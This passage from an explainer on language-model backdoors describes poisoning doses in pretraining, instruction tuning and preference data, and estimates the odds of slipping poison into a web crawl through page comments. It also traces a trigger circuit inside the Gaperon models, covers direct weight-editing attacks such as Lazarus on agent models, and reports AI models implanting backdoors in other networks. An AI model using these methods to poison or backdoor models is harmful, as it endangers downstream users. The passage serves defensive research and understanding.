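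Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the fractions differed by a factor of more than 20. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

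Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another payload, which makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, and that putting more of the examples in each batch leaves fewer such steps.

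The fraction probably matters so little because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on clean text would therefore do little to change the trigger detector, however much of it there is, as with the clean images with a dark trigger pixel. This would also explain why the exact-length trigger was easier to disrupt, since its clean examples did contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

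In the main experiment, model size and the amount of data increased together, so their effects are hard to separate. For a fixed model size, the amount of data varied only fourfold. It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250 for models much larger than 13 billion parameters or for payloads that are harder to learn.

### Harder payloads and smaller doses

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some payloads need far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make a command-line agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) download and run an attacker's script. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with poison only in the pretraining data, and then turned them into agents using clean data. The backdoor therefore had to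 survive later training, which Souly and colleagues had not tested.

One study compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind showed example conversations in which the assistant responded to a trigger with a malicious command. The other stated this rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix, which an inspector might well take for genuine technical writing. The study also compared two triggers: a string of rare punctuation marks, and any file path containing a particular company's name.

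When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the attack on the largest model using prose documents succeeded 92.7% of the time with file paths as the trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. With example conversations, the rates were 3.2% and 0.0%. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths absent from the poisoned data, so the model had learned the general pattern. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a belief about what a situation requires.

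These success rates favour the attacker because they count a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in any of 32 attempts. A prompt that produced the payload in 8% of attempts would count as a success 93% of the time. The measure makes sense for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, but the rates aren't comparable with single-attempt rates elsewhere.

With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts. A matching run with the full dose reached 20.0%. The exact figures are unreliable, because the lower-dose result comes from one run and an intermediate dose gave an even lower rate, 0.8%. The experiments do show that 250 documents isn't enough for every payload, but they can't show whether the count or the fraction mattered, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of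 data.

Developers have also planted harmless triggers in their own models to study this question. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open models whose pretraining data included 50 conversations in which the user asked a question in English, followed by a fixed string, and the assistant replied in German. Each conversation appeared twice. The developers deliberately used very few examples and a behaviour that later training could easily overwrite.

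An unreliable trigger in Apertus would be weak evidence against Souly and colleagues' result. The Apertus models trained on only 100 poisoned documents, half of them repeats, and 100 documents failed to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study. The larger Apertus model also trained on more than 13 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as the largest model in that study, so both the number of poisoned documents and the amount of training data differ from the successful attacks. The poison also consisted of example conversations, the weaker design in Hu and colleagues' comparison. Using 250 or 500 distinct poisoned documents in the same training run would have been a much better test.

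*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers put two trigger sequences in the pretraining data, one meant to switch the output to French and the other to German. The developers released the models as a testbed for methods of detecting poisoning.

### Getting text into a web crawl

To poison pretraining from outside, an attacker must get documents into a dataset that someone else collects and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this through comments on web pages. They simulated the attack on saved pages and posted nothing on live sites.

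Researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages in a recent web crawl. When they replaced those comments with poisoned text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of the affected pages. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data, so 250 poisoned documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need far fewer.

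The 0.13% figure is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3, the dataset whose filters the researchers used. This estimate assumes that a site accepts the comment and doesn't delete it before the crawler arrives. Poisoning the data through online advertisements did not work, because the crawler doesn't extract their text.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. It uses much less data than pretraining, and developers often choose that data more carefully, but some of it comes from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5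 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

For each poisoned example, every dataset also contained one contrasting clean example, a harmful request with a refusal. Only the harmless, unrelated instructions increased independently of the poison. In the formula from the previous section, unrelated data has a similarity q of 0 and doesn't change the result. When there are as many contrasting examples as poisoned ones, the fraction of the trait attached to the trigger depends only on the number of poisoned examples. The fine-tuning result agrees with the formula, but it doesn't show that an attack would still work with any amount of similar clean data. Clarke and colleagues' number lists worked less well when the clean lists greatly outnumbered the poisoned ones.

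The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning varies with the behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues used an inoculation prompt as the condition and no clean data, 200 poisoned examples were enough to produce a misalignment rate of at least 44%. With 50 poisoned examples, adding clean data didn't raise the rate. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

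Someone inspecting the training data would probably notice many poisoned examples. A harmful request with a helpful answer looks wrong even to someone who doesn't recognise the trigger. Poisoned sentiment labels and subtly bad advice are harder to spot, because genuine data contains similar mistakes.

### Preference data

Many developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

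*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an attacker who supplies some of the comparisons. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as better. The backdoor is universal if adding the trigger to any harmful request makes the model comply, including requests that never appeared in the poisoned data. Creating a universal backdoor required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or 5,000 out of 100,000.

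The attack is harder because the poisoned data affects the language model only indirectly. The reward model must first learn to reward harmful answers when the trigger is present. The language model must then produce such answers during training often enough for the reward to reinforce them. Anyone who read the comparisons would see harmful answers marked as better, and if 5% were poisoned, even a small sample would probably contain some.

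### Demonstrations and real attacks

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for less than $100. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model execute remote code. Renascence's *AI Model Poisoning Under $100* (2026), which credits The Register for the story, instead describes the payload as subtly harmful, biased or misleading output. Both are short second-hand accounts. Ten examples can't be compared directly with 250 pretraining documents, because someone who runs the fine-tuning can repeat the same examples many times.

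Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar demonstration. The trigger was an ordinary request to summarise the day's meetings, which a user could easily type without meaning to activate the backdoor. The payload was an attempt to read a file that the company had created for the test. The model answered other questions normally.

These demonstrations show that a person with little money can put a backdoor in an open model and that someone who downloads it may not notice. They are not evidence that criminals or governments have done so. Silicon Sand Studio, a technology newsletter, writes that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. The TrojAI programme likewise found that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Apertus and Gaperon are publicly released models that contain triggers, but their developers planted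 them openly and for research.

It is unclear whether the lack of known attacks means that real attacks are rare or that they go undetected. Attacks could go undetected because users would have little reason to report a working backdoor, and most developers don't publish the training data that outsiders would need to look for poison. But an attacker who wants control over a model's users often has easier options, such as tricking them into running malicious software, so attacks could also be rare.

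## What the condition looks like inside a trained language model

The Gaperon models are well suited to tracing a backdoor through a network, because the triggers and weights are public and the payload is harmless and easy to measure. Each trigger consists of three Latin words. *Gaperon* describes how the developers inserted it partway through English texts that then continued in French or German. The training data contained 25,600 such texts for each language, about 100 times the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, and the models saw each text once. The developers then tested the triggers on 1,000 new English documents.

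| Model size (parameters) | Switched to French (%) | Switched to German (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| 8 billion | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| 24 billion | 99.3 | 99.0 |

This section relies mainly on three 2026 studies by a group at Inria, a French research institute, some of whose members also built Gaperon. Gaperon is a better subject than the Apertus models because the Apertus trigger did not work reliably in preliminary tests for *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026).

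### The route through the 8B model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. It has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which separately select earlier positions to read from, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. The model splits the trigger's three Latin words into nine tokens. When the trigger comes at the end of an English prompt, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the ninth token's position, so information about the other eight tokens has to reach that position.

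The researchers' main tool was activation patching, which compares three runs of the model. In the first, the model gets an English prompt with the trigger, and the researchers save the output of every component. In the second, they replace the vectors of the trigger tokens with random noise, and the model continues in English. In the third, they repeat the second run but give one component its saved output from the first. If this shifts the model's output back towards French, that component carries information about the trigger.

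To measure the move, they used the logit difference D, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The effect of a component is

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise in its place. A component that raised D from −0.9 to 2.3, halfway to 5.5, would have a recovery of 50%.

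Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last position. No single head recovered more than about 3%, but the top ten together recovered 20–25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens at random, all 128 heads they tested had effects close to zero.

The exact layers are less certain. Random noise often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so the researchers reran some measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 then recovered 47%, compared with 1% with noise. The model therefore seems to have gathered much of the trigger by layer 3. From layer 7 on, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

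Between layers 8 and 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position, and no MLP in these layers makes constructive use of it. Attention in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and switching it off did not reliably stop the trigger from working, so its role is unclear.

The MLP in the last layer then turns the signal into French output. It recovered about 62%, nearly three times as much as any other component. The early heads affect the output largely through the last MLP, so these percentages overlap and are not shares of a whole.

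By layer 28, corrupting all eight of the other trigger tokens had almost no effect. Corrupting the last position removed at least about 95% of the effect at every layer. That is less surprising, because the model predicts the next token from this position, and corrupting it could make the output nonsensical.

### Word order

The poisoned texts always had the three words in the same order, but the model learned a looser condition. Kulumba and colleagues tested every order of the words, keeping the tokens within each word intact.

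| Order of the three words | Prompts on which the trigger worked (%) |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9 |
| B A C | 96.6 |
| B C A | 96.4 |
| C A B | 96.4 |
| A C B | 96.2 |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8 |

Shuffling all nine tokens across the words was far more damaging. The model then favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

The researchers suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its three tokens, which have to be in the right order, and then add the words to the residual stream. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order of the words would hardly matter. This doesn't explain why the trigger often fails when its words are reversed. Reversal is the only order that puts every pair of words the wrong way round, and the researchers suggest that later heads may depend on the words being in other positions.

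To make the backdoor respond only to the exact phrase, an attacker would have to add negative examples with the words rearranged, much as Yang and colleagues added negative examples containing fragments of their film-review trigger.

### What the language probes miss

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal vectors. It turns a weighted sum of a vector's numbers into a probability. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. On ordinary French text, the probes gave French a high probability at every layer. On triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and later layers and close to 1 only at the last layer, although patching showed that the signal was present throughout.

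The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction "orthogonal" (at right angles) to French. Suppose French text changes the first coordinate of a vector and the trigger changes only the second. A probe that reads the first coordinate would not detect the trigger.

The researchers couldn't confirm geometrically that the trigger signal is orthogonal to French. For each of the 30 sentence pairs, they subtracted the English vector from the French one to see whether the differences pointed the same way. The differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probes had the most trouble detecting the trigger, the model had no stable French direction to which the signal could be orthogonal. The experiments therefore establish that these probes fail to detect the signal, but not that it is orthogonal to French.

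The detour may have a more ordinary explanation. The probes learned to recognise French text, but a triggered prompt is English text with some Latin at the end, and the model has to represent that the next words should be French. The probes might give similar results on an English request for a French translation. The study didn't test such requests, so it is unclear whether the detour is specific to backdoors. Either way, a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would probably miss this trigger.

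### Reuse of ordinary language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing one of ten fake Latin triggers of the same length. They patched one head at a time and measured how much more likely this made the first token of the correct French or German continuation. To find the ordinary language heads, they compared passages without triggers, one entirely in French or German and one that began in English. They took the ten heads with the largest effects in each test.

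In the 8B model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The paper reports the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined. This is 5/15, or 0.33, for French and 6/14, or 0.43, for German. Across all three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads.

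Many of the same heads were important for Italian and Spanish, even though the developers had planted no trigger for those languages. These heads are therefore a normal part of how the model handles language, not a by-product of the poisoning. The head with the strongest overlap also tended to produce similar output in the two tests. The cosine similarity between its average outputs (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was at least 0.37 in every case except French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

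Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. Removing the shared heads for French had almost no effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models learned so much French that they have other ways of producing it. The French trigger therefore uses heads that it doesn't strictly need, so "hijack" describes the German trigger better.

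The two studies also differ on which heads matter. In the 8B model, most of the trigger heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are in the upper third of the network, including layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no constructive contribution. Unlike Kulumba and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers instead of noise, patched in a head's average output over many prompts, and scored one correct token instead of a set of French ones. Early heads may recognise the trigger while late ones help to produce the chosen language, but neither study tested this directly.

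When the payload is a language the model already knows, the backdoor will probably reuse some of the model's existing mechanisms for writing it. Gradient descent can connect the trigger to the existing mechanisms for French, for example, so it is unlikely to build a second set.

### Features that detect and features that control

Attention heads are fairly large components, and a single number in the residual stream often reflects several unrelated properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate these properties. It is a small network that someone trains to rebuild a vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

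x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each h is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. If only feature 7 is active, with strength 3, the reconstruction is b + 3d₇. People can then look for features that become active on a particular kind of text.

Antoun and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of the two smaller Gaperon models. They compared features on triggered prompts, ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "write in French" could be mistaken for a trigger detector.

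They scored detection by F1, which combines precision (how much of the feature's activity occurs on the trigger) and recall (how often the trigger activates the feature). A perfect detector scores 1. To test control, they ablated up to ten candidate features at once, setting their strengths to zero on triggered prompts. They also tried steering, adding a feature's direction to the model's activations on prompts without a trigger.

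The next table gives results from layer 15 of the 8B model, with one SAE per row. An SAE's reconstruction loses some information, so the before-ablation column shows how often the trigger still worked with the reconstruction in place.

| Trigger | Output the SAE was trained on | Best F1 | Target language with trigger, before ablation (%) | Target language with trigger, after ablation (%) | Target language from steering, no trigger (%) |
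|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97 | 100 | 1 |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82 | 3 | 89 |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 94 | 90 | 0 |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has a nearly perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features controlled the behaviour. The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests why. The residual stream already carries the signal by layer 15, so although an attention head or MLP in that layer may respond to it, removing that response leaves the signal in place.

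At layer 26, detection and control were mostly weaker. With SAEs of the same design and training data as those in the table, the best F1 was 0.87 for French and 0.74 for German. Ablation lowered the rate of French by at most 6 percentage points and the rate of German by up to 73. Steering reached 28% for French and 1% for German. Another SAE design reached an F1 of 0.96 for both languages, but its features had almost no effect on the language of the output.

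The 89% steering result is the best from a search over settings. A second residual-stream SAE at layer 15 had four times as many features and an F1 of 0.998, but steering with it produced French on only 4% of prompts. Two others detected the trigger perfectly, but their reconstructions removed the backdoor even before any ablation. A single direction can switch the model to French, but an investigator might easily train an SAE that doesn't contain it.

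The SAE that gave the strongest French result had one feature that was the best detector for both triggers. The comparison text for each trigger didn't include the other trigger, so a feature that responded to both could still score well. Using an F1 threshold of 0.8, Antoun and colleagues found features shared between the triggers in 13 of 27 layers in the 8B model and in none of ten layers in the smallest model. The larger model may therefore have a partly general detector for planted phrases and handle the choice of language separately.

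The researchers attribute the failure of German steering to a lack of German data, which made up less than 1% of the training mixture, but this can't be the whole explanation. One feature from an SAE they trained on data without any triggers switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. A single direction can therefore push the model into German, but the features they had selected by their response to the trigger didn't provide that direction.

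The last layer contained features of another kind. One was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activity was on triggers, and it mostly promoted common French words. Ablating it together with two similar features raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%. Earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French, and these features only reflected that.

### Comparison with a program's branch

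A programmer could find an if-statement by searching for its test and remove it by deleting a few lines. In the 8B model, many attention heads perform the test together. The closest thing to a variable holding the result is the residual stream at the last position, but that vector also carries everything else the model uses to predict the next word.

The transformer also differs from a program in that it runs every layer on every prompt, while a program runs only the branch it has selected. The trigger changes what the layers add to the running total, as in the soft branching described earlier. On prompts ending in the trigger, this total favours French strongly enough that the model nearly always switches. A reversed trigger works less reliably, whereas a program would either accept or reject it.

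The payload has no separate code either. The model learned to write French from ordinary French text. Its last MLP processes both the trigger's signal and the signals for ordinary language, so deleting that MLP would remove much more than the backdoor.

A different architecture can make the condition more like a branch. *BadEngram* (2026) studied a small four-layer transformer with a lookup memory, in which gates control how much of the retrieved information reaches the rest of the model. Training only the parameters that merge the memory with the model produced an attack success rate of 90.3%. In another version of the attack, closing the gates at the trigger tokens reduced the rate to 0.32%, even though the rest of the model still received the trigger. Gaperon has no such memory, so its backdoor could not be built on existing gates of this kind.

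### Harmful payloads and fine-tuned backdoors

Kulumba and colleagues have traced the three-stage route only for the French trigger, in one of the three model sizes. They also tried the German trigger, but the patching results were too noisy to interpret. They warn against assuming that other kinds of backdoor work the same way.

French is an easy payload because nothing in the model's training discourages it, whereas a harmful payload often requires behaviour that safety training has suppressed. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether backdoors with harmful payloads reuse existing components, but some evidence suggests they do. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined models backdoored to answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger made the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, so the backdoor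 may work through the model's existing distinction between the two. Alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers, so the learned condition was looser than the planted one, as with Gaperon's word order.

Fine-tuning might produce a different structure from pretraining, because it starts from a finished model and uses far less data. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on 1,000 examples, with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. They planted three backdoors, which made the models assign news to the wrong category, give a fixed refusal or comply with harmful requests. Probes detected triggered inputs with 90–100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. These probes were trained to detect the trigger rather than French, as the Gaperon probes were, so the two results don't conflict. A defender would need examples of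 triggered inputs to train such a probe.

Yu and colleagues also report that removing about 3% of the attention heads lowers the attack success rate by about 90%, which would make the condition much more concentrated than in Gaperon. This doesn't hold for the fixed-refusal backdoor. In their own results, removing 32 heads, about 3–4% of the total, left success rates of 69.5% in Llama-2 and 90.6% in Qwen2.5. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, got 65.2% and 74.2% on new prompts. These figures still overstate the effect of removing heads, because many of the answers not counted as successes were refusals in slightly different words. When all refusals are counted, the Llama-2 model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. Removing heads also made answers to ordinary requests worse. For this payload, then, the heads identified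 in the fine-tuned models don't contain the whole condition, and they also contribute to ordinary answers.

The important components can also change layers. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) studied a model that had acquired its backdoor during training on human preferences. Disrupting a single attention head reduced the attack's success most when the head was in layer 5 or 11. After the researchers planted another backdoor, the most important heads were in layer 7. Layer numbers from one model are therefore a poor guide to where a backdoor operates in another, or even in the same model after more training.

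The kind of poison matters too. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared wrong-label and clean-label attacks by running a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. In a news-classification task with wrong labels and a phrase as the trigger, the trigger and the poisoned weights together raised the target's logit relative to the correct class by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing. Any working backdoor should produce this pattern, so the paper's result about the features behind it is more informative.

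Zeng and colleagues found that when the poisoned examples had wrong labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential SAE features became strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger. One had an average activation of 14.1 in that case and at most 0.5 otherwise. With correct labels, only 10 to 16 features behaved this way, and another 23 to 26 responded to ordinary inputs as well as to the backdoor. The study used known triggers and mostly classification tasks, so open-ended behaviour may differ. Gaperon's poison resembles the wrong-label kind, because an English text continues in a language that doesn't fit. Its clear trigger detectors may therefore be a poor guide to clean-label backdoors, whose features are more involved in the model's ordinary processing.

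Two backdoors that both switch the output language can look different inside the model. In Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the trigger "Michael" moved the residual stream strongly in the same direction as an instruction to answer in German. Their comparison used an instruction, while the Gaperon probes used French text, so the results may differ as much because of the choice of measurement as because one model was fine-tuned and the other pretrained with the backdoor. Running both measurements on the same model would help to settle this. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether backdoors with different triggers and payloads share an internal mechanism.

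## Putting a backdoor in without training

Someone who can edit a network directly doesn't need gradient descent to find the condition. They can set the weights of a trigger detector by hand, such as the four-pixel one, and give it a sharper threshold than training probably would.

Direct edits can also change far fewer weights than training does. Gradient descent moves every weight that affects the loss, so training on poisoned data changes almost every weight. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) compared the two approaches on a small digit classifier. Fine-tuning on poisoned images changed 214,748 weights (91% of the total), and the attack succeeded on 99.8% of triggered images. A direct edit changed six weights and succeeded on all triggered images.

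But the attacker needs access to the finished model, not just to some of its training data. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide this access, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. An attacker can also edit a public model and republish it. Many people download compressed, fine-tuned or merged copies instead of the original release, so an altered copy from an unfamiliar account wouldn't necessarily look odd.

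### Handcrafted backdoors

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin turned existing neurons in trained image classifiers into trigger detectors and connected them to the target class, without using poisoned training data. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on four datasets and four architectures. The backdoors also evaded many defences of the time, which relied on patterns that poisoned training tends to leave.

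*BadEdit* (2024) applied direct editing to language models. It builds on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model, such as who holds an office, by calculating a small correction to some of its weights. BadEdit uses such a correction to link a trigger to a payload. It needed only 15 examples and reached success rates of up to 100%.

These methods were less suited to long, exact payloads. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that later methods of this type lose control over exact wording as the target text gets longer. A wrong word may not matter in a false statement, but it can make a computer command fail. The methods also required an expert to choose which part of the model to change and work out the formula for the correction.

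### Dormant neurons in an agent model

At Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues developed Lazarus, a method for models that act as agents. It overwrites dormant neurons, which can be removed with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. These neurons give the attacker spare capacity for a second rule, much like the pixels that are dark in every clean MNIST image.

Each repurposed neuron promotes one token of the payload when the trigger is present, so a longer payload needs more neurons. A short payload can still do a lot of damage, because one command can download and run a much longer program. The extent of the damage depends on the agent's permissions. In the main experiments, the payload was a harmless command that printed fixed text.

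The researchers changed seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for command-line work, using 23 recorded sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the complete payload in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. Changing six of its neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393.

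Lazarus still uses some gradient descent, but in one version the researchers calculated the new weights directly. This usually gave a high success rate but could badly distort the model's ordinary predictions. They measured the distortion by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities for the next token. In one setting with Nemotron it was 2.82, so the edited model gave the original model's typical choices only about a seventeenth of their former probability (e^2.82 ≈ 17).

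The other version adjusts the edited neurons with a few hundred gradient steps and leaves every other weight unchanged. This reduced the divergence in that setting to 0.0022, a difference of about 0.2% in probability. The success rates given above come from this version. For Nemotron and Qwen, gradient steps starting from the neurons' original weights still gave success rates of 78–98%, so the direct calculation helped but wasn't essential. Lazarus is therefore better evidence that a backdoor can fit into a few neurons than that an attacker can implant one without gradients.

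The success rates also don't measure how often a working agent would carry out the command, because the researchers checked the model's predictions in recorded sessions and supplied the correct earlier tokens of the payload at each step. A simple classifier could tell some triggered sessions from the others better than chance, using the text before the trigger appeared, so the edited neurons may have responded partly to the surrounding context.

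Another difficulty for the attacker is that different agent programs expect commands in different formats. The researchers made a single edit to Qwen meant to work across formats. The edited model produced the full command in 74.8% and 26.2% of triggered test sessions for two agent programs whose formats were in the fitting data, and in 40.0% for a third whose format was not.

The edits had small effects on ordinary work. Qwen completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before editing and 37 after either of two edits. It had only one attempt at each task, so the difference could be due to chance. On one set of competition maths problems, its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.5% with one edit and 60.4% with the other. On another set, its accuracy hardly changed.

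Microsoft had not seen attackers using Lazarus when it announced the method on 10 November 2026, according to Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the attack as turning a model into a "sleeper agent". Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that this "framing gets ahead of the evidence", although he thought the research was a good reason to prepare.

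### Language models as weight editors

Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. It discovered that dormant neurons could be edited individually and chained to produce a payload of several tokens. Researchers then spent months formalising and testing the idea.

In weight-space programming, a language model inspects and edits another network's weights without training it. Takehi and colleagues introduced the term in November 2026, after using GPT-6 Astra to improve a small model's mathematical reasoning by changing 0.016% of its weights. Several groups soon tested whether language models could insert backdoors this way.

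Wang and colleagues gave the editing models the least help. Each of five language models received only a network's weights and a plain description of the desired backdoor, with no examples of the task and no way to run the network or compute gradients. The targets were the digit classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorted news articles. All five language models implanted the backdoor in the digit classifier without reducing its accuracy on clean inputs.

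| Editing model | Weights changed in the digit classifier | ResNet-18: attack success (%) | ResNet-18: clean accuracy (%) | Qwen: attack success (%) | Qwen: clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before editing) | – | 1.3 | 92.0 | 0.9 | 94.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100 | 90.5 | 100 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100 | 83.5 | 0.9 | 94.5 |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100 | 85.8 | 0.9 | 80.7 |
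| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.3 | 91.6 | 1.0 | 94.8 |

Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. On ResNet-18 and Qwen, its edits reduced clean accuracy about as much as fine-tuning on poisoned data did, or less. Some of the other edits would have been easy to notice. Although DeepSeek changed the fewest weights of any successful ResNet-18 edit, the edited network labelled 24% of ordinary pictures from other classes as aeroplanes, the attacker's target class.

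The 100% figures describe the edited networks that Wang and colleagues tested. Their records of editing attempts are incomplete, so the chance that a new request would succeed is unknown.

The six-weight edit may also have produced a looser condition than the one requested, so that part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. The trigger was a white patch of nine pixels in the corner, and six changed weights are too few to give each pixel a new weight. The reported tests used only clean images and complete patches, so they don't show whether a partial patch would work.

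#### Editing with feedback

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the editing model run the network it was changing. They used another version of DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive model, as the editor and gave it a few hundred labelled reviews. It had to make a small language model call positive reviews negative when a particular symbol stood alone at the end of the prompt. The editor could not train the network and received no advice about where or how to change it.

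All 18 editing sessions produced a working backdoor, across three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The average success rate was 99.2% on the kind of review used for editing (film or business) and 97.6% on the other kind. A session cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes on average.

A closely related DeepSeek model had failed on a language model in Wang and colleagues' study. The triggers and tasks were different, but being able to test each attempt probably explains much of the improvement. The editor's first attempts worked on 67–90% of triggered positive reviews in the development data, but they also raised the error rate by 25 to 55 percentage points on at least one kind of near-trigger, such as the symbol doubled or followed by a full stop. After several revisions, the worst increase was under four points on average. Of the 436 calculations the editor attempted across all sessions,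 171 failed, so it was correcting its own mistakes rather than following a known procedure.

The backdoor that responded most selectively to its trigger was also the smallest. In one session, the editor changed a single neuron, with 6,144 weights, in a model with 1.24 billion parameters. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of film reviews and 100% of business reviews that contained the trigger. Near-triggers raised the error rate by at most 0.05 points, and answers to ordinary reviews didn't change. By comparison, the French trigger that Gaperon learned from poisoned text usually still worked with its words in the wrong order.

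The other 17 sessions changed much larger parts of the model, and their conditions were less exact. Backdoors made with business reviews leaked more when the researchers tested them on film reviews, which are longer and more varied. Near-triggers then raised the error rate by about 9 to 11 points in the worst case. The editor had not seen a wide enough range of text to rule out every other input that might activate its detector.

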